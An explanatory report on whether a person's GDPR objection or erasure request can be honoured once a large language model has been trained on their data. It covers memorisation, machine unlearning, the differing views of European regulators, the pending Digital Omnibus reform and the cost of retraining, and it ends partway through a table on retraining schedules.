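# Can an individual's objection be honoured after a large AI model has been trained?

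## What does a person object to, and what has training already done with the data?

Developers train large AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, on enormous collections of text. Much of this text comes from the web, and a good deal of it concerns identifiable people, who usually do not know it has been collected. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person object to the processing of their personal data (the right to object, Article 21). The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and here is usually the model's developer, must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. A successful objection can also entitle the person to have the data deleted (the right to erasure, Article 17).

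A developer can easily honour an objection that arrives before training by leaving the documents concerned out of the dataset. After training, those documents have already altered the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and nobody can simply delete a name from the weights. Computer scientists work on this problem through machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, date its use as a proposed answer to GDPR deletion requests to around 2016.

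### Three requests that sound alike

"Stop using my data" can mean at least three things. The mildest is that the controller should leave the person out of future data collection and training runs. A block list can achieve much of this. *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), guidance from the CNIL, France's data protection authority, recommends one as good practice for web scraping. People supply the details that identify them on particular sites, and the controller's software skips those entries.

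The person may instead want the controller to delete their data from the stored dataset. That data is hard to find because training datasets are not sorted by person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, concedes in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that a developer may struggle to establish whose data a scraped collection contains. A controller that cannot identify people need not gather extra information just to answer requests, but the CNIL points out that the person can make the search possible by supplying a username or an image. Even if the search finds everything, the controller must still decide how much to delete. Bogen and colleagues give the example of photographs, where deletion could cover only pictures of the person alone, family photos as well, or every picture with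 the person in the background.

The most demanding request is to remove the data's effect from the model. In *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report commissioned by the EDPB, Shrishak takes erasure to involve both the personal data used in training and the influence of that data on the trained model. A developer can delete a person's row from a dataset, but the trained model has no separate row for that person to delete.

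A controller can grant any one of these requests and leave the others unmet. Deleting 300 documents from a dataset does not change a model already trained on them, and a developer that removes their influence from that model could still train the next one on them. The order of these steps can also matter, because many unlearning methods that need less computation than retraining calculate their corrections from the documents to be removed, as *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) explains. A controller that deletes the documents first no longer has the data such a method needs. People who write to a developer seldom know any of this, so it is sensible that the CNIL wants organisations to tell them whether their request has been interpreted as being about the training data or the model, as the National Law Review reports.

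Often the person is mainly worried about what a chatbot tells strangers about them. An output filter, which is a check outside the model's weights, addresses that worry directly by stopping the system from showing certain information, but it doesn't change the dataset or the weights.

### Where the data sit

The EDPB divides scraping into four steps: setting the collection criteria, extracting the pages, cleaning them, and structuring and storing the result. A developer may keep files from several of these steps, so there may be more than one stored dataset. The developer may also have started from a collection that another organisation scraped and still holds.

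Then there are the weights, which the rest of this section mostly concerns.

A deployed chatbot can also draw on a search index or database outside the model. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves documents and passes them to the model with the question. If an answer about the person comes from there, the remedy is ordinary deletion, and the model's weights may be irrelevant. The request may also have to go to someone else. According to *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, it should go to the provider or third party that added the database to the system. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds caches, summaries and the long-term memory of AI agents to these sources. Deleting a source page does not by itself delete a summary the system has already made from it.

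Finally, models have copies and successors. Meta released the weights of Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, to the public, and no later correction at Meta will change the copies people have downloaded. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) also reports that Meta used the large model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models. A person's text could therefore have reached a small model through both its own training data and the large model's output. The CNIL expects a developer that retrains a model to give its users the updated version, if necessary with contracts that oblige them to use it. That is workable for business customers but looks much harder when strangers have freely copied the weights.

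### One person in 15 trillion tokens

Suppose a person appears in 300 documents: some news items, a staff page and many old forum posts. Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At about 500 tokens each, the documents come to 150,000 tokens. The whole training corpus has 15 trillion tokens, so the person's share is one part in 100 million. The developer uses the corpus to train a model with 400 billion weights. These illustrative corpus and model sizes are close to those of Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion weights and which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

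Training starts from weights with random values and improves them in a long series of small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of text from the corpus and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. It then measures how wrong the predictions were. From the errors it calculates the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives the direction, up or down, in which a small change to that weight would increase the error, and how steeply. It then moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign:

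new weights = old weights − (small number × gradient at the old weights for this batch)

Meta's Llama Team used batches that grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens, on a schedule of 1.2 million steps. At 16 million tokens per batch, the model in the example needs about 940,000 steps to go through its corpus once. If the developer shuffles the documents, the person's 300 will fall into about 300 different steps, roughly one in every 3,100. Each document makes up about one part in 32,000 of the text in its batch. It still contributes to the gradient for practically every weight, but training averages its contribution with those of the other documents in the batch. This is why one person's contribution has no specific location in the model. The CNIL calls the contribution of each piece of data "diffuse" and says methods for tracing it are still being researched.

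Logging the 300 steps and subtracting the person's part later would not work, because the size of each step depends on the steps before it. Take a model with a single weight that starts at 0, where each training example moves the weight halfway towards the example's own value. The first example has the value 4, so the weight moves to 2. The second has the value 10, so the weight moves to 6. Without the first example, the second would have moved the weight from 0 to 5. But subtracting the logged first step, which was +2, from the final weight of 6 gives 4. The log was accurate, but it recorded the second step as +4, and without the first example that step would have been +5. Shrishak lists this dependence among the main obstacles to erasure, because an update that relies on one data point affects every update after it.

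With one weight the correction is easy to work out. In a deep network it is much harder, because small differences can grow. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, changed one copy very slightly, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing even a single weight was enough to lead the copies to distinct solutions. The same change made later was not, and networks that had already been through a first round of training were orders of magnitude more stable. These networks were far smaller than the one in the example, so the result may not hold for it. If it does, leaving out one forum post near the start of training would change almost every weight in the finished model, even if only by tiny amounts.

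### Influence, memorisation and inference from other people

Here, influence means any difference that a piece of training data made to the weights. That difference may be only a changed decimal place, which is not yet a privacy problem. Memorisation is narrower and means that the weights store the data in a form that someone can extract. All 300 documents have influence, but perhaps only a few facts from them, or none, are memorised.

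*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides the best controlled evidence on what separates the two. The researchers planted synthetic biographies and other texts at random in corpora of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, some once and others up to 256 times. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on the corpora and tried to extract the details. When a biography appeared 16 times in the smaller corpus, the 8-billion-weight model supplied a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy if the questioner already had most of the others. It did much worse if the questioner had only the name. Memorisation also varied by type of detail, so a model could yield one fact from a document and fail on another.

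The strength of the trace a text left depended on how often the text occurred relative to the size of the corpus. The same number of copies left a weaker trace among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. On that ratio alone, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion, and the person with 300 documents would seem fairly safe. But Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorise after fewer repetitions, and the model in the example is fifty times the size of their largest. Because the larger corpus makes memorisation less likely and the larger model makes it more likely, these experiments don't support a forecast for one person.

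The 300 documents are also not copies of each other. Meta's Llama Team, for instance, removed near-duplicate documents before training. The remaining texts repeat facts in different words, which is enough for a model to memorise them. When Wei and colleagues planted paraphrases of a biography in the training data instead of exact copies, the model still reproduced the details. At high repetition, the 8-billion-weight model even answered questions that contained only the name more accurately than the same model trained on exact copies. In the example, then, the model is more likely to memorise the person's employer, which perhaps 100 of the documents mention, than the wording of any single forum post.

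The difference between influence and memorisation is clearest in the effect of timing. In the Hubble runs where the texts were inserted only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run. Yet Kwok and colleagues found that a tiny change alters the final network most when it is made early in training. A document from the first days of training can therefore have a large influence, in the sense that the weights would all be different without it, while leaving nothing about the person that anyone could recover. A person who objects only to disclosure would then have little reason to object to that document's use, but a person who objects to any use at all still would.

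A model can also produce information about the person that never came from their documents. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer who retrains a model without a person's data, but with data on many similar people. A user then types in what is publicly known about the person, such as their age group and address, and the model produces a statement about their health, which may well be correct. Removing all 300 documents would not prevent this, because the output comes from patterns in other people's text and from what the user supplied. According to the CNIL, the provider is not responsible for personal data in an output that comes from statistical inference on the user's prompt rather than from the model's "memory"; the user of the system is. From the outside, however, it can be hard to tell a correct guess from a memorised fact, because both look the same on the screen.

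### What would count as removal

In unlearning research, the forget set is the training data that someone has asked to have removed, here the 300 documents. The retain set is the rest of the training data.

The obvious standard for success is the model that would exist if the developer had trained on the retain set alone. There is no single such model, however. Training picks its batches at random, and large runs split the work across many processors whose timing varies, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Researchers therefore compare probability distributions, meaning the whole range of models that a procedure might produce and how likely each one is. Three terms follow from this:

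- Exact unlearning is a procedure whose result has the same probability distribution as training without the forget set.
- Certified removal is a procedure with a proved bound on how far its result can be told apart from a model trained without the forget set.
- Approximate unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if the forget set had not been used, without a proof that it does.

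The literature uses these terms less consistently than this list does. For example, Bogen and colleagues use "inexact unlearning" for methods that come with proofs, while Shrishak uses "approximate unlearning" for methods that lack strong guarantees. Xu and colleagues stress that exactness is a property of the distributions, so agreement on a finite list of test questions cannot establish it.

All three definitions take the forget set as given. Suppose the developer searches for the person's name and finds 280 of the 300 documents, but misses the 20 that use a nickname. Those 20 are then in the retain set, so even a flawless exact procedure will not remove their influence or anything the model memorised from them.

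## Does the legal right to object reach a model that is already trained?

The GDPR gives people rights over personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It has no separate rule for model weights, so for the person whose 300 documents went into the corpus, how far an objection reaches depends on where the developer still processes information about them after training. The stored dataset is clearly covered if it still holds the documents. European authorities disagree about whether the trained model is covered too.

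An objection can also fail earlier, for reasons that have nothing to do with the inside of a model.

### Legitimate interest and the right that comes with it

Anyone who processes personal data under the GDPR needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. A developer that scrapes the web can hardly collect consent from millions of people, so it will usually rely on legitimate interest, Article 6(1)(f). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish authority, divides the test for this basis into three steps. First, the developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a chatbot that helps users. Second, it must need the data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it. Third, the interests and rights of the people in the data must not override the developer's interest. For this last step, the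 EDPB wants authorities to consider, among other things, whether the data were public, what privacy settings the source website offered and whether people knew their data were online.

The legal basis for training matters because Article 21(1) of the GDPR gives a right to object only where the processing rests on legitimate interest or a public task. If a person's interests or rights outweigh the developer's legitimate interest, the training was unlawful, and the person can demand erasure under Article 17(1)(d) without objecting first.

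A developer can improve its legal position by making it easy to object before training. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it, and letting people opt out without giving reasons, which is more than Article 21 requires. An objection honoured at this stage keeps the documents out of the training run. Neither measure helps people who learn about the training only afterwards.

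### What the objection has to overcome

Under Article 21(1), a person must object "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". Someone who has left a violent partner would have such grounds if their old forum posts reveal where they now live. A general dislike of AI probably would not be enough. Only objections to direct marketing need no reasons, and the controller must always honour them.

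The burden then shifts to the controller, which must stop processing the person's data unless it demonstrates "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. Much depends on whether the controller has to justify using these particular documents or may defend the model as a whole. If it has to justify using the documents, it is hard to see what grounds could be compelling, because they make up one part in 100 million of the corpus and the model would be practically as useful without them. Its case is far stronger if it may cite the whole model, the people who use it and the cost of retraining it. The wording of Article 21 favours the narrower comparison, because it concerns the processing of data about the person who objects. A developer can reply that after training nobody can separate that data from the rest of the model.

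When an authority finds an infringement, the EDPB lets it consider technical and financial feasibility in choosing a remedy, which can go as far as an order to delete the model. Article 21 has no such clause. A developer could therefore lose a dispute over an objection and still avoid having to delete the model.

While an objection is undecided, Article 18(1)(d) entitles the person to a restriction, under which the controller may keep the data but, with few exceptions, may not use them. For a dataset, this means setting 300 files aside. If the weights also contain the person's data, the article, read literally, would require the developer to suspend the model during every undecided objection, which looks unworkable for a popular chatbot.

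If the objection succeeds, the controller "shall no longer process" the data. This rule applies to future processing and does not undo past training. At a minimum, a successful objection keeps the data out of the next training run. It affects the current model only if running that model also counts as processing the person's data.

### What counts as erasure

Under Article 17(1)(c), a controller must erase a person's data after an objection unless it has overriding legitimate grounds for the processing. Article 17(3) makes exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information, which a developer could invoke for facts about politicians and other public figures. Under Article 19, the controller must also tell recipients of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The EDPB thinks this duty may apply when one company develops a model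 unlawfully and another deploys it.

The GDPR does not define erasure clearly. According to the Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era*, past decisions have recognised several forms of it, including purging the data, anonymising them, and delisting, where a search engine stops showing a result. For a trained model, these forms would impose very different duties. Purging in a strict sense would mean removing the documents' influence. Anonymisation would only mean that nobody can obtain the person's data from the model any more, so any influence that does not involve memorisation could stay. Delisting resembles an output filter. According to the post, it is debatable whether approximate unlearning could meet the strict standard of some privacy laws, and a weakness of filters is that the data remain.

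Anonymisation seems to fit the GDPR best, because the law does not apply to anonymous information. It would satisfy a person who worries about disclosure, but not one who objects to any use of their text.

### One month to answer, if the controller can find the person

Article 12(3) gives the controller one month to tell the person what it has done, and up to two more if the requests are complex or numerous. If the controller refuses, it must give its reasons within the first month. Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University who also works at the law firm Morrison Foerster, writes for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that retraining a sophisticated language model generally takes several months. Even a developer willing to retrain for one person would probably have to answer before it finished. Within the deadline, "effective" can realistically mean a cleaned dataset,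 an output filter or a firm commitment about the next model.

The controller may also reply that it cannot identify the person. Article 11 allows this if the controller demonstrates that it cannot do so and the person supplies no details that make identification possible. Article 11(2) on its own suspends the right to erasure but not the right to object. However, Article 12(2) allows the controller to refuse both kinds of request.

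Moerel doubts that details supplied by the person help much in finding their data in text. Developers clean and rearrange documents before training, so a search for the original file can find nothing even though its content is in the dataset. A comparison is more likely to work with images and video. Moerel also sees a conflict between authorities' demands that developers strip personal data from the training text as far as possible and that they be able to find individuals in it. A record of whose data is where would help with requests but undo some of the anonymisation.

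A chatbot's answers might make it easy to find someone whose data the controller cannot locate in 15 trillion training tokens. The EDPB proposes that people could report cases in which a model reproduces their data, and what triggers it, so that the controller can repeat the test and assess unlearning techniques. This helps only people whose data the model has memorised and who notice it in the answers.

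### Are the weights personal data?

People who consented to training, for instance as users of the developer's own service, can withdraw their consent instead of objecting. Article 7(3) lets them do this at any time, without giving reasons and without a test of compelling grounds. Training completed before the withdrawal remains lawful, but Article 17(1)(b) then requires the developer to erase their data unless it has another legal basis for keeping it. This duty applies to the model itself only if its weights contain the data.

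The EDPB's answer is that it depends on the model. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, as the EDPB puts it, and someone may be able to get it out even though the model contains no readable records. Some models contain personal data by design, such as one that a developer adapts to imitate a particular person's voice. Any other model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

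- that someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model
- that someone obtains such data through queries, deliberately or by accident

Authorities must consider all the means the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The cost and time of an attempt matter, as do the available technology and any extra information the other person might have.

This is a demanding standard, and the controller has to supply evidence that the model meets it. Asserting that the model is anonymous is not enough, and if the documentation does not convince an authority, it can find that the controller has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Successful tests show resistance only to the attacks they covered, and a model that anyone can use may need stronger testing than one that only employees can reach. An output filter does not make the weights anonymous, because authorities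 must also consider direct access to the model. With published weights like those of Llama 3, anyone can run the model without the filter.

For the 300 documents, this is a test for memorisation. If a forum post slightly changed the model's weights but nothing from it can be recovered, it is not personal data in the model, so there is nothing in the model to object to. The person's employer, which 100 documents mention, might be personal data in the model. The Hubble experiments suggest an intermediate case, in which a detail is much easier to extract for someone who already knows most of the others. Whether that counts depends on who is reasonably likely to ask. A former partner or colleague may know enough to extract the detail even if a stranger does not. The EDPB also treats membership inference, which means working out whether a particular text was in the training data, as realistic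 in some cases. Learning that a post from a patients' forum was in the training data could itself reveal something about its author.

It is unclear whether people can object to the operation of a model that contains other people's data but not their own. The EDPB assesses the model as a whole, so a single person's extractable data is enough to bring it under the GDPR. Article 21 concerns data about the person who objects. A model could fail the EDPB's test because it memorised a celebrity's biography, yet hold nothing about an ordinary forum user. The wording of Article 21 suggests that the forum user could not then object to the model's operation. The burden of proving what the weights contain about that user would matter a great deal, since the developer can run extensive tests and the user usually cannot.

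### The view that rights stop at the model

In July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite position in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). Its first thesis is that merely storing a language model is not processing, because the model stores no personal data (reproduced in poklaszlo, *Do large language models store personal data?*, 2024). The authority accepts that a chatbot may output personal data, but argues that the trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals" (quoted in Bloomberg Tax, *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, 2024).

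According to a summary on datenrecht.ch, it follows that people can exercise rights such as erasure over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model, and that unlawful training does not automatically affect the use of the model. MoFo's *Do LLMs store personal data* (2024) attributes the same position to the Danish authority.

Other German authorities disagree. The BfDI (2025), Germany's federal data protection commissioner, states that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the Baden-Württemberg authority holds that a person may be identifiable from the numbers an AI system uses to encode data. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the law firm VISCHER, argues that whether a model contains personal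 data depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the output, so the same model could contain personal data for one user but not for another.

Hamburg's thesis is hardest to defend for memorised data. The EDPB points out that information can relate to a person even in a form that only machines can read, as long as software can extract it. A compressed file, for example, can contain personal data without any legible names. When a model can complete a biography from its training data, as in the Hubble experiments, the weights evidently preserve some association with that person. If a model has memorised nothing about someone, under both positions there is no personal data about them to erase. The positions therefore differ in practice for people whose data can be extracted, and for them the EDPB has the better argument. National authorities should also take "utmost account" of its opinion,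 although each still decides case by case.

The Munich Regional Court reached a similar conclusion under copyright law in November 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case brought by Germany's collecting society for songwriters, it held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the lyrics' presence in the weights was a reproduction of the works. The court relied on the fact that simple prompts produced the lyrics. The first-instance judgment does not bind other courts or decide what counts as personal data, but it weakens the argument that a model cannot contain a text because its weights are only numbers. The analogy is limited because copyright protects a song's wording, whereas the identity of a person's employer is personal data in any wording. Proving that a model has memorised such a fact may therefore require quite different evidence from proving that it can reproduce lyrics.

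### Are rights over training data beside the point?

Moerel's criticism in the IAPP article is more practical and applies whether or not Hamburg is right. Deleting a document from the dataset does not change the existing model, and even a new model trained without it may give the same answers. In Moerel's view, authorities that insist on rights over training data mislead people about what those rights can achieve. They encourage people to make requests that developers will routinely refuse, rather than requests about outputs, which developers can fulfil.

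Moerel also objects to opt-out lists. Article 21 gives no discretionary veto, so a list that anyone can join without giving reasons goes beyond the law. Most people will never register, which could leave them worse off if developers treat silence as permission. Moerel proposes that developers anonymise training data and block personal information in outputs for people who are not public figures. For public figures, developers would act on requests only at the output stage, much as search engines do, and could refuse where the public's interest in the information prevails.

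Moerel's argument is persuasive about disclosure, but it assumes that disclosure is the only harm the law should address. Article 21 gives a right to object to processing, whether or not the data ever appear in an answer. Blocking outputs also leaves extractable data in the weights. Removing the data from the dataset is still useful, because otherwise the developer will train its next model on the same documents. Moerel's premise that nobody can make a trained model forget is a technical claim, and how far it still holds depends on the unlearning methods.

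### The pending reform

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. A new Article 88c would confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI systems. A paper by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, lists "an unconditional right to object" among the safeguards. People could object without giving reasons specific to their situation, and the controller could no longer refuse by citing compelling grounds. But the change would not settle whether a trained model's weights are personal data, or what a developer must do with them after an objection.

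The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in Joint Opinion 2/2026. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* explains that they see no need for a special provision because developers can already rely on legitimate interest in some cases. PPC Land's *Europe’s privacy watchdogs reject Commission’s plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that, if legislators keep the article, the two bodies want it to mention the three-step test explicitly. They also found it unclear how the unconditional right would apply to automated decisions. The privacy organisation noyb, founded by the activist Max Schrems, similarly concludes in its own *Digital Omnibus* that companies would still have to carry out the test and that many other questions about AI training would stay open.

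The Council's position changed several times during 2026. In April, its Presidency proposed dropping Article 88c. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus): Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) lists the concerns of several governments. They wanted the GDPR to stay neutral between technologies and not single out one legal basis. They also argued against strengthening the right to object, fearing that an unconditional right "may prove challenging" to implement, partly for technical reasons.

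Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the deletion of the AI provision as final. About five weeks later, a compromise text of 21 May again contained language suggesting that AI development may rely on legitimate interest, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (2026). Supporters of the reform were not satisfied. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) still counted the AI provision among the Council's deletions and complained that what was left had mostly moved into recitals, which explain a law but are not binding in the way its articles are. Sweden's business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, also saw a step in entirely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*.

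On 21 October 2026, the governments agreed on their negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The text, document ST 14756/2026, restores the provision as Article 88bis. It confirms legitimate interest as a possible legal basis, but replaces the unconditional right with a reference to Article 21, with all the conditions described above. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal basis. That would be a small extension, since Article 21(1) now covers only two of the six legal bases. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the reference adds nothing because Article 21 applies anyway. This is correct for training based on legitimate interest, which is the usual case.

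The Council's rule on sensitive data, such as health information, may matter more for trained models. As Cornelißen describes it, developers are allowed to have such data in their training material only incidentally and must delete what they find. Where deletion is technically impossible, they must prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. An earlier draft from Cyprus's Council presidency had a similar exception for cases where erasure would take disproportionate effort, "such as re-engineering the AI system or model", in the words of Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Both drafts accept that personal data can remain in a model, contrary to Hamburg's thesis, and that suppressing the output can sometimes stand in for erasure. Oddly, they allow this explicitly only for the most sensitive data. A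 developer would surely argue that suppression should also be enough for ordinary data, such as the details on a staff page.

Reactions to the October text differed sharply. Schrems, who had warned of an AI data "land grab" in September (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026), now spoke of "digital expropriation". noyb reads the text as making the use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. Cornelißen disagrees, because the balancing of interests is part of Article 6(1)(f) and stays in place. Even on that reading, an explicit article would probably make it easier for developers to defend how they balance those interests. Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, defended the whole package, and its minister Thomas Byrne said it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member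 states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

noyb also writes that Germany supported the change, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Both may be true, since the German objections that Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training. Nothing is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Until those negotiations produce a law, the existing Article 21 applies.

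### California's different route

California has addressed the status of models more directly, by statute. Section 1798.105 of its Civil Code lets consumers ask a business to delete personal information about them. They need no special grounds, and the business cannot refuse on a general balancing of interests, although the law lists a number of exceptions. AB 1008, an amendment in force since January 2025, clarifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files and AI systems that can output personal information. This approach, like the EDPB's, looks at what a model can output.

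The right is also limited to information that the business collected from the consumer, and the law's definition of personal information leaves out much of what is publicly available. The person with 300 news items, staff pages and forum posts would gain little from it, because the developer scraped those documents from other people's websites. Someone whose private chats a developer used for training would have a much better claim. Even then, the statute does not specify how the business should delete information from the weights.

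## What would retraining without the person's data cost, and what would it remove?

The most direct way to remove the 300 documents from the model is to delete them from the dataset, scrap the model and train a new one on the rest. Shrishak considers this the method that effectively implements the right to erasure, but notes that it is very expensive for large models. Much of the research on machine unlearning exists because of that expense.

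### Retraining as the standard

Retraining starts from random weights and uses neither the old model nor the deleted documents, so nothing can pass directly from them into the new weights. That makes retraining exact without further argument, and *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026), a mathematical paper, calls the guarantee "immediate".

A method that starts from the old model has to show how close it comes to the same result as retraining. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", accepts several ways of measuring the distance, but always measures it from a model retrained without the forget set. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) points out that comparing the new model with the old one shows how much it has changed, but not whether it has changed in the right way.

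Since training is partly random, equally valid retrained models can differ widely. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports tests on nine small language models with up to 1.7 billion weights. When the researchers repeated the retraining with new random draws, the scores for individual facts shifted. About one in ten of these shifts exceeded 0.93 nats, which is a factor of about 2.5 in probability. One retrained model might therefore give the person's real employer a probability of 10%, while another, equally valid one gives it 25%. If an unlearned model gives 20%, that does not by itself show that the unlearning failed.

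Developers can remove some of the randomness. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, wrote software that makes its V4 models' calculations reproducible bit for bit. But a developer retraining without the 300 documents would still have to decide whether to leave gaps in the batches, fill them with new text or move all later documents forward. Each choice leads to different weights, so retraining without the person's data has no single correct result.

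### The bill for 300 documents

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard estimate of how much calculation a training run takes:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Predicting a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating the gradient takes about four more. A training run with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

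If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 25 million chip-hours and costs $50 million at $2 per chip-hour. A cluster of 16,000 chips would need about 65 days. The assumed speed is realistic, since *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 3.8 to 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on NVIDIA's GH200 chips, about 40% of their theoretical maximum.

Retraining would cost $50 million whether it left out 150,000 tokens or a single forum post. Leaving out 150,000 tokens saves about 15 minutes of work on one chip, which would make the new run 50 cents cheaper than the original.

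DeepSeek-V3, an older model, provides a check on this arithmetic. According to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), it uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million chip-hours, for about $5–6 million. With the assumed speed and price, the formula gives 2.3 million chip-hours and $4.6 million, both somewhat too low. The estimate can be much too low for less efficient runs. *EngGPT2* (2026) puts the cost of its model at €500,000, on older chips that averaged 21% of their maximum speed. At the example's rates, the estimate would have been about $80,000.

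Thomson-1.0-Large, from August 2026, is one of the newest models with a published compute figure. *Thomson* (2026) estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10²³ operations, about one-eightieth as many as in the example. But the paper's subtitle describes "continual learning of frontier models", so the figure presumably covers only further training of existing models. The developer could repeat that further training without someone's documents, but this would not help if the original model was also trained on them.

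*Apertus* (2025) is a better comparison because its figure covers pretraining, the long main phase in which a model learns from the whole corpus. It reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations for the version with 70 billion weights, based on a count of the operations in each part of the network.

For newer and larger models, the cost has to be estimated with the formula. Many of these models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and the formula counts only those active weights. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion weights, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active, on 33 trillion tokens. Both would be cheaper to retrain than the model in the example, which uses all its weights for every token. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation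 that tracks AI computing, is the one for xAI's Grok 4.

| Model | Operations | Basis of the figure | Cost at the example's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 4.6 × 10²³ | developer's estimate, probably further training only | $0.6 million |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | formula | $9 million |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | developer's estimate | $9 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | formula | $13 million |
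| The example | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | formula | $50 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate | $700 million |

The last figure fits with Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which puts the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most of these estimates leave out the stages after pretraining, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. These stages start from the pretrained weights, so a developer who retrained the model would have to repeat them. NVIDIA, for example, trained more than ten specialist models after pretraining and combined their skills in the final one. Newer chips should reduce the cost somewhat. Thomson's figures imply more than three times the example's speed per chip, although such chips probably also cost more per hour.

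Small models cost much less to retrain. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a model with 3 billion weights that took 40 hours to train on 160 chips, which would cost about $13,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A developer of such a model could retrain it for one person and still reply within a month, so some developers cannot plausibly refuse on grounds of cost.

Outsiders can seldom check such a refusal. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 open-weight model releases. Only two fully met the audit's requirements for disclosing the computing used in the final training run. Some of the others gave chip-hours or budgets without enough detail about the method or the stage of training. Epoch AI also found that several developers give too little information for a direct estimate.

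The expense also limits research. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* used only small models because every test needed its own retrained model, plus repeats to measure random variation. Retraining five models the size of the one in the example would cost $250 million. For the largest models, the retrained model that would serve as the standard for judging unlearning therefore usually doesn't exist.

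### Sharing one run among many people

A developer can collect requests and retrain once for all of them. If 10,000 requests share a run, each costs $5,000, but most people then wait much longer. Suppose that 10,000 requests arrive evenly over each year and that a run takes 65 days:

| A new run starts | Cost per request | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| every month | $60,000 | 2½ months | 3 months |
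| every three months | $20,000 | 3½ months | 5 months |
| every year | $5,000 | 8 months | 14 months |
| every two years | $2,500 | 14 months | 26 months |

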